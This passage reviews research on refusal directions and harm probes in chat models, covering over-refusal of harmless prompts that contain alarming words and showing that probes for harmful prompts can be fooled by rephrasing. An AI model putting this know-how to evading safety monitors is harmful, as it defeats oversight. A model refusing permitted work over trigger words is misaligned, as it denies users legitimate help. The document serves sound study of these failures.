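Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, compared a model's representations with its own behaviour, whereas the earlier experiments used labels from lexicons, annotators or software. They derived a direction from pairs of harmful and neutral words, showed that it predicts whether a chat model refuses a request, and scored 71,583 English words by how far each one moves the model along it. These scores measure refusal, which can differ from harm. A regression can predict a word's score from its input embedding, although the word's own vector does not lie along the direction.

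*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) traces research on refusal directions to 2024, when researchers found that a single direction in a chat model's hidden states strongly influences refusal. Adding this direction can make the model refuse even harmless requests. The researchers computed the direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Whole requests differ in many ways, so such a direction cannot show how much a single word contributes.

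### Crossing 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words

Zhang and colleagues studied eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, with up to 27 billion parameters. They developed the method on Qwen3.5-4B, and most of the detailed results also come from that model.

They appended a word to a prompt and took a late layer's hidden states at the last two tokens before the reply. These tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed text that separates the user's message from the model's answer. Because they are the same for every prompt, any difference between their hidden states must come from the text before them.

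Each of 24 harm words had a neutral partner of the same length, such as "garden" for "bomb" and "compass" for "illegal". The team appended all 48 words to each of 96 prompts, which gave 2,304 combinations of a prompt and a word pair. For prompt $p$ and pair $w$, the shift is

$$D_{pw} = h_{pw}^{\text{harm}} - h_{pw}^{\text{neutral}}$$

The subtraction cancels the effects of the prompt and of ending it with a stray word. The remaining difference reflects more than harm, however, because "bomb" and "garden" also differ in topic and valence, and words of equal length can differ in frequency.

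### Four parts of each shift

The team split every shift into four parts:

$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

The shared part $\mu$ is the average of all the shifts. The prompt part $A_p$ is the average shift for prompt $p$ minus $\mu$, and the word part $B_w$ is the average shift for pair $w$ minus $\mu$. The interaction $I_{pw}$ is the remainder, which depends on the particular combination of prompt and pair.

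As an example with single numbers instead of vectors, suppose two words cause shifts of 5 and 3 in one prompt, and of 2 and 2 in another. The overall average is 3. The first prompt averages 4, so its prompt part is 1, and the first word averages 3.5, so its word part is 0.5. The overall average and these two parts add up to a predicted shift of 4.5 for the first word in the first prompt. The actual shift is 5, so the interaction is 0.5.

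The prompt, word and interaction parts each average to zero, so the mean squared lengths of the four parts add up to the mean squared length of the whole shift. The table gives each part's share in Qwen3.5-4B.

| Part | Second-to-last token | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all prompts and words | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Specific to the prompt | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Specific to the word | 0.15 | 0.16 |
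| Interaction of prompt and word | 0.23 | 0.30 |

At the second-to-last token, the shared part is twice as large as the word part. If the 24 words had moved the hidden state in unrelated directions, the shared part would be only about 1/23 as large as the word part. A shared baseline can't explain this result, as it might for the 55 harm probes, because here each harm word has its own neutral partner.

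For 21 of the 24 pairs, the average shift had a cosine of 0.82 to 0.96 with the shared direction. High cosines are easier to get at this position, just before the reply, than elsewhere. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that hidden states there vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four other models. In three of them, the cosine between unrelated directions could reach 0.4 or 0.5 by chance. The cosines for the 21 pairs are well above that.

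The other three harm words are "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effect on refusal. The shared direction therefore fits some kinds of harm better than others. It also depends on the choice of words, since including more weapons in the list would have moved the average closer to them.

### Unseen words and prompts

To test the direction, the team divided both the prompts and the word pairs into four groups. For each test group, they recomputed $\mu$ using only the other prompts and pairs. The projection of the shift was positive in 95% of the held-out cases, compared with 50% for a random direction.

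This shows that the direction applies to new harm words from the same list, but it does not rule out that the direction reflects valence. The link to behaviour is more informative. After the team removed the average effects of each prompt and each word, the size of the projection still had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the change in refusal.

The team computed a separate direction for each of the eight models. In a test with 136 held-out prompts, they inserted harm words and compared the resulting shift along the direction with the rise in refusal. The rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.77. In every model, the correlation was higher than for at least 997 of 1,000 random directions.

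They also changed the hidden states directly by adding 1.5 times the average shift. With no harm word in the prompt, this raised refusal by 4 percentage points in Llama-3.2-3B and by 39 in Qwen3.5-2B, with the other models in between. Random directions of the same length changed refusal by at most 2 points, so the direction causally influences refusal. They also found that some wording changes modestly lower refusal of harmful requests.

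### The vocabulary table

The team then used the direction to score words. They appended each of 71,583 words to 48 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmless requests that sound harmful. Qwen3.5-4B wrongly refuses all 48. A word's score is the average change in projection that it causes:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{48}\sum_{p=1}^{48} \frac{(h_{p+w} - h_p)\cdot \hat\mu}{\sigma}$$

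Here $h_p$ is the hidden state for the prompt alone, $h_{p+w}$ is the hidden state with the word appended, and $\hat\mu$ is the shared direction scaled to length 1. Dividing by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the projection across the benchmark's harmless prompts, puts the scores on a common scale. The team added the changes at the two tokens.

Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes have the highest scores. The top ten include "rapist", "infanticide", "erotic" and a slur for Black people. Nine of the ten are not in the team's own lexicon of 99 harm words. Words for weapons and hacking score lower, but still well above most of the vocabulary. All 99 lexicon words are above the 84th percentile, and 52 are in the top 1%.

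The score is a projection, so it depends on both the size of the shift a word causes in the hidden state and how well that shift aligns with the shared direction. A weapon word could therefore cause a large shift and still score low, if the shift were mostly along another direction. But "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade" also had a weak effect on refusal, so poor alignment is not the whole explanation.

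A word's rank is more meaningful than the sign of its score, because zero is not a natural boundary between words that encourage refusal and words that discourage it. The formula compares appending a word with appending nothing, so the zero point depends on what appending any word does to the prompts. In this table, 70% of words score below zero. In a second table, which the team built from 40 ordinary harmless prompts that the model almost never refuses, only 4.6% do.

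### How stable the ranking is

The ranking is very stable within one set of prompts. When the team split the 48 prompts into halves and built a table from each, the two tables had a rank correlation of 0.95 and shared, on average, 81 of their top 100 words.

The ranking depends heavily on the kind of prompt. The table from wrongly refused prompts correlates at only 0.32 with the one from ordinary prompts. The next table shows the percentiles of five harm words in both.

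| Word | Wrongly refused prompts | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "bomb" | 97 | 70 |
| "gun" | 98 | 65 |
| "hack" | 99 | 49 |
| "meth" | 98 | 42 |
| "shoot" | 91 | 25 |

The four-part split helps to explain this. The prompt part moves every word's score by the same amount, and the word part is the same in every prompt, so only the interaction between prompt and word can change the order of the words. Since random halves of one prompt set agree so closely, the interaction must vary systematically between the two kinds of prompt. The shift depends on the text around the word as well as on the word itself, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a property of the word.

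The two sets of prompts differ in length as well as refusal rate. The ordinary prompts have 90 to 170 words and the wrongly refused ones average 19, so a single appended word makes up a much larger share of a wrongly refused prompt. Scoring words on short ordinary prompts would show how much of the disagreement comes from length.

The first table predicts behaviour better. The team appended 40 words to 64 new prompts, half of them harmless and half harmful, which Qwen3.5-4B refuses about half the time. The change in refusal had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the scores in the first table and 0.55 with those in the second. The team had chosen 16 of the 40 words because the two tables disagree about them, which widens the gap between the correlations. For example, "proteins" and "phytoplankton" have high scores in the second table but left refusal unchanged. So a word can move the hidden state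 along the direction in one kind of prompt without affecting refusal in another.

The tables also differ between models. Those for the seven other models correlate with one another at 0.29 to 0.81, and with the table for Qwen3.5-4B at 0.36 to 0.76. Each of the seven comes from only eight prompts, so some of the disagreement could be noise. A standard formula estimates the reliability of an average over $k$ prompts from the reliability $r_1$ of a single prompt:

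$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

The correlation of 0.95 between halves of 24 prompts each implies an $r_1$ of about 0.44, and a reliability of about 0.86 for eight prompts. If the other models are similarly consistent, noise would limit the correlation between two tables to roughly 0.86. Most of the disagreement between the models with the lowest correlations is therefore real rather than noise.

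Even so, 60 words are in the top 1% of all eight tables. If the rankings were unrelated, there would almost certainly be none. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) found a similar mixture with a different method, estimating how much each token contributes to a false refusal. Models from the same family often reacted to the same tokens, and tokens related to theft or insults ranked high in several families.

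### What a word's own vector predicts

The scores come from the end of the prompt, after the model has processed the word. To find out how much of a score is already present in the word itself, the team used ridge regression to predict it from several representations of the word without any prompt. They kept words with the same stem together, so a regression could not learn the score of "hacking" from "hack". The results use Qwen3.5-4B and the table of scores from ordinary prompts.

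| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation with the score |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens, frequency and length | 0.46 |
| Input embedding | 0.78 |
| Hidden state of the word alone | 0.83 to 0.84 |
| End of a chat message containing only the word | 0.87 |
| Projection of the word's own hidden state onto the direction | −0.35 to 0.04 |

The input embedding predicts the scores well, explaining 53% of their variation, even though no layer has processed it. Frequency, length and number of tokens account for part of this, but they explain only 17% of the variation.

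Yet the last row shows that high-scoring words do not lie further along the refusal direction than other words, and at some layers they tend to lie further back. Ranking words by projecting each word's own vector onto this direction would therefore give a useless or partly reversed order.

The two results are compatible because a regression can choose its weights, while a projection uses a fixed direction. Let $x$ be the vector of a word by itself, and suppose that the later layers turn it into a shift $Mx$ at the end of the prompt, where $M$ is a matrix. The word's score is then

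$$\hat\mu \cdot (Mx) = (M^{\top}\hat\mu) \cdot x$$

A regression on $x$ can learn the weights $M^{\top}\hat\mu$ and predict the score perfectly. Projecting the word's own vector onto $\hat\mu$ uses $\hat\mu$ as the weights instead, which can be orthogonal to $M^{\top}\hat\mu$.

An invented example in two dimensions shows this. The refusal direction is the second axis, and the later layers copy the first entry of a word's vector into the second position and discard the rest.

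| Word | Own vector | Projection of own vector | Shift at end of prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.2 | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 |
| Weapon | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.6 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Flower | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.3 | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 |

The first entry of each word's vector predicts the score exactly, so a regression on the vectors would find it. But projecting the same vectors onto the refusal direction ranks the slur last, because the information does not lie along the direction that matters at the end of the prompt. A real model's layers are not a single matrix, but the same reasoning applies.

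### Where the shift arises

The internal workings of Qwen3.5-4B fit this explanation. At the harm word, 70% to 88% of the difference between the harm word and its neutral partner is specific to the word, and it barely predicts refusal. At the end of the prompt, the shared part is larger than the word-specific part from layer 12 of 32 onwards. The MLPs, where Lee and colleagues looked for toxic vectors, contribute 73% of the shift along the direction, and nearly all of the shift arises from layer 18 onwards.

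An MLP processes each position separately, so the MLPs at the end of the prompt cannot directly access the harm word. Other parts of the model must first carry information about the word to that position, and the MLPs then turn it into a shift along the refusal direction. The model's standard attention layers gave the harm word no more weight than its neutral partner. Direct reading of the word through these layers produced only 1% of the shift along the refusal direction, but may have carried much more information along other directions.

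*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division in 18 pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. Linear probes could already tell harmful from harmless prompts in the pretrained models, and tuning did not systematically improve the probes. But in all 18 pairs, tuning increased the extent to which MLPs made refusal words more likely after harmful prompts than after harmless ones. The median share of this effect that came from the final quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%.

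Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, found a milder mismatch in Ouro-1.4B, a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers four times. A probe trained on the hidden states after the first pass separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.960. The refusal direction from the last pass reached only 0.880 on the same hidden states, because the refusal directions after the first and last passes had a cosine similarity of 0.412.

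### Reading harm from a word's position

These results do not invalidate the earlier experiments with static word vectors or slur pairs. Hoeken and colleagues computed their direction from word vectors and used it to score other words' vectors from the same layers. The mismatch arises when researchers take a direction from one place in a model, such as the end of a prompt, and apply it to another, such as an input embedding.

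They do show that a projection's failure to separate two groups of words is weak evidence that the model lacks the information to distinguish them. If slurs and flowers have the same projection onto a refusal direction, the model may still distinguish them along another direction.

Even a successful regression shows only that information is available, not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from human vision. Researchers can decode the kind of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorize it.

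The regression can also rely on any property that correlates with a high score. Grindrod and Grindrod found that the input embeddings of RoBERTa-base include separate clusters for military terms, body parts, strongly negative adjectives and informal speech. If Qwen's embeddings are structured similarly, a regression could predict much of the score from a word's topic, valence and register. Zhang and colleagues compared the input embedding with frequency and length, but not with human ratings of valence. Adding those ratings to the baseline would show how much the embedding adds to the prediction beyond valence.

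The correlation of 0.78 also applies only to the table from ordinary prompts, which predicts refusal less well than the main table. The input embedding might predict the main table's scores better or worse.

### Refusal and harm

The highest-scoring words show why refusal is a poor measure of harm. "Erotic" ranks above "bomb" in the main table, although most erotic writing harms nobody. "Antisemitic" is among the top ten in the second table, although people often use it to condemn hatred of Jews. Models may refuse sexual content because of their developers' policies, and a word can score high because it often appears in requests that such policies cover.

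A refusal can also depend on how the model interprets the word within the prompt. When the team appended the ten highest-scoring words from the second table to 20 ordinary prompts, the refusal rate rose by 37 percentage points more than with neutral words. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. For example, a model may refuse because it misinterprets a sexual term at the end of a message as a request for sexual content.

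Context also affects how prompts project onto the direction. The team compared safe and unsafe prompts from XSTest, a set of questions for detecting false alarms, in which "kill" was the most influential word. The projections separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.998, so the word alone does not determine the projection.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) supports the claim in its title by comparing hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. Harmful instructions clustered together at the end of the instruction, whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the prompt, instructions clustered by whether the model refused them, so a harmless instruction that it refused lay close to harmful ones.

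They then added directions from the two positions to the hidden states for harmless instructions, and asked the model whether each instruction could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes. The answer usually stayed no when they added the refusal direction, even though that direction could make the model refuse the same instructions. Zhang and colleagues took their hidden states from the end of the whole prompt, where refusal dominated in this experiment. Repeating this test with their direction would show whether it also changes a model's judgment of harm.

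A direction that raises refusal need not involve harm. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of request that a model should not simply answer, including dangerous requests, incomplete ones, and requests for something the model cannot do. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically only 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Such an increase is good evidence that a direction influences refusal, but it does not show why the model refuses. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of up to five independent directions that all control refusal, so a single score may capture only part of what makes a model refuse.

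Zhang and colleagues also did not compare models before and after safety training, so they cannot show that it produces the word scores. Reblitz-Richardson made this comparison for a refusal direction in OLMo-3. The direction in the trained chat model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the direction computed from the same prompts in the pretrained model, which suggests that later training created most of it.

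Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found one way training can make a model more sensitive to words. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful requests with different replies. One copy learned replies that opened with a stock refusal and then gave reasons, while another learned only the reasons. The first answered 40% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to blow up a balloon, and the second answered 65%. Both still refused nearly all harmful requests. Kim and Kim suggest that repeating a stock refusal across many requests teaches the model to associate refusal with the words those requests share. If so, a word's refusal score depends partly on how developers phrased the refusals in the training data, which is unrelated to how harmful the word is.

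## Whether probes respond to harm or to wording

A probe that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones may have learned the typical wording of the harmful prompts in its training data rather than harm itself. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence that probes rely heavily on wording. Their probes had almost perfect accuracy on familiar data but missed most harmful prompts from new datasets. The probes also flagged harmless requests that kept the phrasing of harmful ones. The models classified harmful requests correctly when the team asked them directly, so a probe can fail even when the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

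### Familiar and new datasets

The team tested seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They represented each prompt by the last layer's hidden state at its last token. They then trained a support vector machine on these vectors. This standard classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same two datasets as the training prompts.

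In a harder test, probes were trained to separate Alpaca's everyday instructions from one of two malicious datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They were then tested on harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, and on harmless questions and instructions from Dolly. The probes recognized only 0% to 43% of the harmful prompts, depending on the model and datasets, but classified 79% to 95% of the Dolly prompts correctly.

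Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on one set of prompts and chose the threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in that set. On a second set, the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts. A badly placed threshold could explain part of this drop, because the scores still separated the toxic prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful, with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.84.

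The threshold cannot fully explain Wang and colleagues' results, though. In 9 of their 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench prompts than of the harmless Dolly prompts. If harmful prompts had still tended to score higher, an overly strict threshold would have missed many of them, but it would not have caused the probe to flag a larger share of the harmless ones.

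Sentence form may partly explain why the probes missed more of the harmful prompts after training on ForbiddenQuestions. That dataset consists of questions, whereas most prompts in Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench are instructions. A probe that treated questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would do well on the familiar data and miss most of the new harmful prompts. But it would also flag the many questions in Dolly, and these probes classified 89% to 95% of Dolly correctly, so they must have used other cues as well.

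Changing the layer made little difference. After training on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval, probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models all classified less than half of AdvBench as harmful. The pretrained versions of these models gave similar results, so instruction tuning did not cause the failure.

The team also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short word sequences. With single words and word pairs, accuracy on the familiar data ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and was mostly above 0.95. Wording alone is therefore enough to sort these datasets. The probes may not have relied on it, though, because two classifiers can reach the same answers from different cues.

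### Harmless requests in harmful phrasing

To find out which cues the probes used, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of the harmless prompts malicious.

The paper's later analysis makes clear that low accuracy on the altered prompts means the probes misclassified benign content as malicious. An earlier passage makes this result easy to misread, because it predicts that a probe that responded to harm would be less accurate on those prompts. That prediction would make sense only if the correct label were still "malicious".

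GPT-4o then rephrased the altered AdvBench and HarmBench prompts without changing their harmless content. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The table shows the results as false-alarm rates, the share of harmless prompts that the probes labelled malicious.

| Model | Source of the prompts | Harmless content, original phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
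| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

In this test, the probes appeared to respond much more to phrasing than to harm words. They usually still labeled a prompt "malicious" when its harmful content was replaced but its original phrasing was kept. Harm words probably had some effect too, since replacing them changed the label to benign for 8% to 37% of the prompts.

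The rise after rephrasing is harder to interpret. All the rephrased prompts are harmless, so a probe that labels anything unfamiliar benign would score 100%, and in the earlier test the probes came close to labeling everything in HarmBench and AdvBench benign. There is no comparison with harmful prompts that GPT-4o rephrased in the same way. If the probes labeled those benign too, their high accuracy on the harmless prompts would not show that they had recognized the content as harmless.

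The replacement words are another weakness. The team asked GPT-4o for words that look or sound like the originals, such as "book" for "bomb", so the probes may have responded partly to similar spelling, or to odd sentences such as the one about bread.

Harm and phrasing also predicted the labels equally well in the training data, so the probes could have learned either one. Every prompt phrased like those in AdvBench was harmful, and every prompt phrased like those in Alpaca was harmless.

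### Alarming words in safe questions

Harmful-sounding words can also cause false alarms. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts whose vocabulary resembles that of unsafe ones. It has 25 prompts for each of ten kinds of resemblance, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech, definitions and historical events. The researchers made small edits to produce 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, they changed a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) into one about killing a person.

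Röttger and colleagues designed the prompts to test chat models, and found that the original Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe ones. They attributed such refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words or phrases. When Wang and colleagues applied their probes to the safe prompts, the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of them.

Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms on XSTest to trigger words, but every XSTest prompt is a question. If a probe had learned to associate questions with malicious prompts, it would flag many of these prompts whatever words they contained. Testing the probe on similar questions without alarming words would show how much of the false-alarm rate comes from vocabulary.

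Other studies make it likely that probes respond partly to vocabulary. Tsatsos' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Shah and colleagues trained probes for 55 harms, and these gave a sentence about kitchen knives a high score for "weapons".

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect. When the researchers removed the most predictive words from prompts, the AUC of their probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, which suggests that the probes depended strongly on those words. If the removal had only taken away information, the AUC would have fallen to about 0.5. Instead, the probes usually scored harmful prompts below harmless ones, perhaps because removing the words changed the harmful prompts more.

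### Why wording persists in hidden states

If later layers replaced the words of a sentence with its meaning, a researcher could avoid the problem by choosing a late layer. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues tested this with groups of three sentences. Each group has an anchor $a$, a paraphrase $p$ with the same meaning, and a distractor $d$ that shares many of the anchor's words but means something else. One group is:

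- Anchor: "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake."
- Paraphrase: "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon."
- Distractor: "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake."

The team represented each sentence by its last token's hidden state or by the average over all its tokens, and scaled the vector to length 1. A layer succeeds on a group if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. With $\delta$ for the distance between two vectors and $D$ for the set of groups, the success rate is

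$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(a,p,d)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\delta(a,p) < \min\{\delta(a,d),\, \delta(p,d)\}\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the distances were unrelated to meaning or wording, the success rate would be about one-third.

Word overlap caused errors at every depth in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, though errors were less common in the later layers. Two other models, trained to judge whether texts have similar meanings, were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or place, but struggled when only a property or a relation changed, for example when "open pizza boxes" became "closed pizza boxes".

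Errors were most common in the middle layers, where linear probes also had the most trouble identifying individual tokens. A researcher who picks a layer because its tokens are hard to identify may therefore still get vectors that depend strongly on wording.

The test also compared ways to summarize a prompt. On the groups with different names, the last token's hidden state, which Wang and colleagues used, did consistently worse than the average over tokens.

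A probe can still succeed when the success rate on this test is poor, because distance reflects every difference between two vectors, while a probe can ignore most of them. Suppose, leaving out the scaling, that the first entry of a vector represents wording and the second represents meaning. Let the anchor be (0, 0), the paraphrase (3, 0) and the distractor (0, 1). The anchor is three times as far from the paraphrase as from the distractor, so the test fails, but a probe that uses only the second entry separates the two meanings perfectly.

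### When the probe fails but the model does not

Wang and colleagues instructed three of the models to answer "Yes" if a prompt was harmful and "No" if it was safe. Accuracy was 96.5% to 99.8% on AdvBench and HarmBench, and at least 99.8% on Alpaca and Dolly. The models could therefore identify nearly all the harmful prompts, including most of those the probes had missed.

The failed probes show that a particular classifier, trained on particular data, did not learn a distinction that carries over to new prompts. The same kind of classifier might learn one from different training data.

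However, the models' success on the direct question does not show that the probes had the same information. The probes read hidden states from the prompt alone, and a model may work out whether a prompt is harmful only when the question is added. The team also does not report asking the models about the bread prompts or XSTest, so the models' judgments might depend on some of the same cues as the probes do.

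### When a successful probe proves little

A probe's success can be equally misleading. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation preserves all the information in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. In their part-of-speech test, a small neural network was about as accurate as the linear probe on the real labels, but it also reached 92.8% accuracy on random labels. Its selectivity, the difference between its accuracy on real and random labels, was only 4.5 percentage points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe.

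*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that accuracy on random labels reflects only the probe. Its method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. The method would be the study's least trustworthy probe if judged by this gap, called selectivity, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. One reason for such a conflict is that a vector that makes a word easy to identify also makes its random label easier to learn, so accuracy on random labels depends partly on the representation.

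For harmful prompts, the greater problem is that a probe can be highly selective and still rely on wording. Suppose that nearly all the harmful prompts are questions, nearly all the harmless ones are instructions, and a probe has learned only that difference. It could be 99% accurate on the real labels and about 50% accurate on random ones, which gives it a selectivity of 49 points. Random labels therefore can't show whether the probe responds to harm or to wording, and neither can the shuffled toxicity scores of Waldis and colleagues.

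### Better training data and better probes

Matching safe and unsafe training examples can make wording a less useful cue. Tsatsos trained linear probes on XSTest using the hidden states of four pretrained models, and tested them only on kinds of prompt absent from training. The safe and unsafe prompts in each test shared alarming words that were mostly new to the probe. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73, so the probes must have used something in the hidden states beyond simple text patterns.

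Much of this advantage disappeared on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark by other researchers. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. Training on matched pairs therefore helped more in some models than in others, and the probes still did not fully separate prompts that sound harmful from prompts that are harmful.

In the related task of detecting malicious instructions hidden in other text, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found a larger benefit from adding matched harmless examples to the training data. In applications that the training data covered, the false-alarm rate fell from 80% to 17% on one kind of harmless text and from 98% to 11% on another.

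Another approach is to stop a single word from deciding the result. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, did this for conversations about biological and chemical weapons. Their probe gives every token a score $z_t$ and averages the scores over the latest 16 tokens to get a window score $\bar z_t$. An earlier design gave most weight to the highest window, so one alarming term could dominate. The new probe averages the $K = 8$ highest windows:

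$$z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \text{top } K} \bar z_t$$

The training also penalizes uneven scores in harmless conversations. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the probe's detection rate was about 36% higher than that of strong earlier designs.

To test whether the probes react to keywords, the team collected 448 harmless prompts, such as crossword clues and translation requests, about 64 alarming biological terms. Every probe did worse on these than on the main test sets, and so did a language model that the team had fine-tuned as a classifier. The new probe's AUC was 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points higher than the earlier design's. The team acknowledges that the new probe still has trouble with long professional conversations full of technical terms.

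The gain may be modest because the windows overlap. Each window starts one token after the previous one, so a single token appears in up to 16 consecutive windows, and the eight highest-scoring windows can all contain the same alarming word. Non-overlapping windows would require evidence from different parts of the conversation.

### Checks for a study of word lists

A study of a toxic lexicon can use several of these controls, starting with the word-count baseline. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that this baseline reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity data and on attempts to get around a model's safeguards. On sentiment it reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that used hidden states. When the baseline already reaches 0.98, a probe can score only slightly higher, so its AUC gives little evidence that it has learned more than vocabulary.

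The baseline needs enough training data for a fair comparison. Its AUC on toxicity was 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples but 0.836 with 500. Researchers can also make the test harder by choosing prompts on which the baseline does poorly, as Zhang and colleagues did when selecting harmful prompts for their study of refusal.

When a study uses a list of single words, its probe can be compared with a classifier that uses only spelling, length and frequency, and with another that uses static word vectors. A word-count classifier doesn't help here because it has no information about words absent from its training data. If the study places its words in sentences, a word-count classifier can still test whether the surrounding text predicts the label.

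Researchers can test whether a probe responds to more than a listed word by comparing texts with matched vocabulary. A study could use four kinds of text: a threat containing "bomb", a news report containing "bomb", a threat with no word from the lexicon, and a news report with none. A probe that detects threats should score both threats above both reports, while one that detects the word will score the two texts containing "bomb" highest.

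*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses matched pairs to train a safety classifier, with 155,769 harmless counterparts to harmful prompts. Each counterpart keeps the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, but has a legitimate purpose. Because a different purpose usually requires some different words, *HaloGuard 1.0* overstates its case when it describes intent as the only remaining cue. Tsatsos' text classifier did better than chance even on the closely matched prompts of XSTest, so probes tested on matched pairs still need to be compared with a text baseline on the same pairs.

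Testing a probe on data from a new source helps detect reliance on cues specific to one dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* leaves each of 18 datasets out of the training data in turn and tests on it. For word lists, a probe can be trained on one lexicon and tested on another that different people compiled. The neutral words must also be new, because a probe could otherwise succeed by recognizing the familiar ones and labelling everything else harmful. If accuracy drops on the new lists, reporting AUC as well would show whether the probe ranks the words less well or only its threshold no longer fits.

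## Words whose harm depends on speaker, date and language

The checks described so far all assume that the word list's labels are correct, but a label often fits only some uses of a word. "Snowflake" is an insult in a political argument and a piece of ice in a weather report, and one speaker can use a slur to express hatred while another uses it to express affection. If a study counts every use of these words as harmful, a probe that classified each use correctly would get a poor score.

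### Words with harmless senses

In *A Computational Exploration of Pejorative Language in Social Media*, Dinu, Iordache and colleagues (2021) treated pejorative language as a choice between word senses. They collected 2,903 English, 881 Spanish, 770 Romanian and 149 Italian words that dictionaries mark as derogatory. The English words that also appear in WordNet, a dictionary database, have about three senses each.

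The listed words were a poor guide to which tweets were offensive. In a collection labelled by other researchers, they appeared in 78% of the hateful tweets, 44% of those that were offensive but not hateful, and 53% of those that were neither.

Linguists then judged 944 uses of 23 of the English words, drawn about equally from the three kinds of tweet. They judged half of the uses to be pejorative, including 77% of those in hateful tweets and 29% of those in tweets that were neither hateful nor offensive.

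To test whether BERT distinguishes these uses, the team summed the word's hidden states over all 12 layers and trained a separate classifier for each word. On a second set of 313 uses of 11 words, the best classifier was 82.5% accurate, compared with 67.3% for always choosing the word's more common use. The hidden states therefore contain information about the sense. But since each word had its own classifier, the result does not show that BERT represents the pejorative senses of different words in the same way. Training a classifier on some words and evaluating it on others would test this.

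The Spanish evidence is weaker. The team had only ten labelled tweets for each of 12 words, so they sorted each word's hidden states into two clusters and compared the clusters with the labels. Agreement was 69% with a Spanish model and 65% with a multilingual one. They give chance as 50%, but if they matched clusters to labels in whichever way fitted better, random clusters would match about 62% of the ten labels on average. They did not test embeddings in Italian or Romanian.

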